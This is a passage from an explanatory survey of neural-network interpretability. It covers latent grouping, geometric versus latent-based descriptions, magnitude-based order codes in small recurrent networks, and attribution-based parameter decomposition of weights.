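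Grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss parts of a curve, because latents for different parts can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered known groups, such as those for temperature and colour, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text.

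Whether latents or a curve describe a representation better depends on the computation. For the boundary head, the curve gives a much shorter description. If ten latents describe the count and another ten describe the line width, a latent-based account needs up to 100 weights for each head, whereas the geometric account needs two curves and an offset. The geometric account also matches what the head does, because the same matrices rotate every count. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the latent-based account a "complexity tax", although they consider that account true as well.

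Seven latents, one for each day of the week, could represent the days that the model distinguishes, but they would not show the order of the days. Neither these latents nor the circle would explain calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, which depends on the decimal waves at layer 18.

### Order stored by magnitude

The circles and curves so far lie in a few dimensions of their own, so linear methods can still find them. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in this sense. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger counterexample. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine random symbols. These networks process one token at a time and store all the information they keep from earlier tokens in a single list of numbers.

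The smallest networks, with lists of 48 or 64 numbers, stored a symbol's position in its scale. The symbol's vector $e$ is the same wherever it appears, but the network multiplies it by a different factor $s_j$ for each position $j$. Roughly,

$$h\approx\sum_j s_j\,e(\text{symbol}_j)$$

Decimal numbers work similarly. In 352, the three digits share one number line, and their scales (hundreds, tens and units) distinguish them. To change the middle digit from 5 to 7, we add 2 × 10. Csordás and colleagues edited the networks' memory the same way, adding $s_j\,(e_B-e_A)$ to replace symbol A with symbol B at position $j$.

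This gave the intended sequence 83% of the time in the smallest network and 87% in the next smallest. Edits that instead used a separate subspace for each position never worked in these two networks, but they worked 91% of the time in networks with 512 numbers and essentially always in networks with 1,024. The larger networks therefore have a linear code, although edits based on scale also work in them.

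These results refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis for at least some networks. They don't show that language models use such codes, because the recurrent networks have a different architecture and used a separate subspace for each position when they were large enough.

### Splitting up the weights instead

In all these descriptions, researchers start from activations and then study what the network does with them. Another proposal is to divide the network's weights into parts that each carry out one piece of the computation, which doesn't require defining a feature first.

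*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the weights of a trained network, $\theta^*$, as a sum of components:

$$\theta^*=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c$$

A component can include weights from several layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps only the $k$ components with the largest estimates. It then trains the components so that a network built from those $k$ alone gives nearly the same output as the original. An added penalty favours simple components, using the sum

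$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_\ell \text{rank}(P_{c,\ell})$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is among those kept for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads. The aim is the shortest description of the parts of the network that each input uses.

A single small matrix shows how this works:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

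If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input needs only one of the two components, because the other outputs zero. We could also split the matrix into its two columns, but then every input would need both parts. If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the columns would be the better choice. The right way to split the matrix therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

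A component can have a rank above one, so this approach could treat the rotation of a circle as one component, whereas a sparse dictionary would split it among many latents. But the approach depends on accurate attributions, and gradient-based attributions can miss threshold effects. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests that other attribution methods may also work. Size is also a problem. If every component has a number for each weight, 1,000 components for a model with 8 billion weights would contain 8 trillion numbers, unless the method compresses them.
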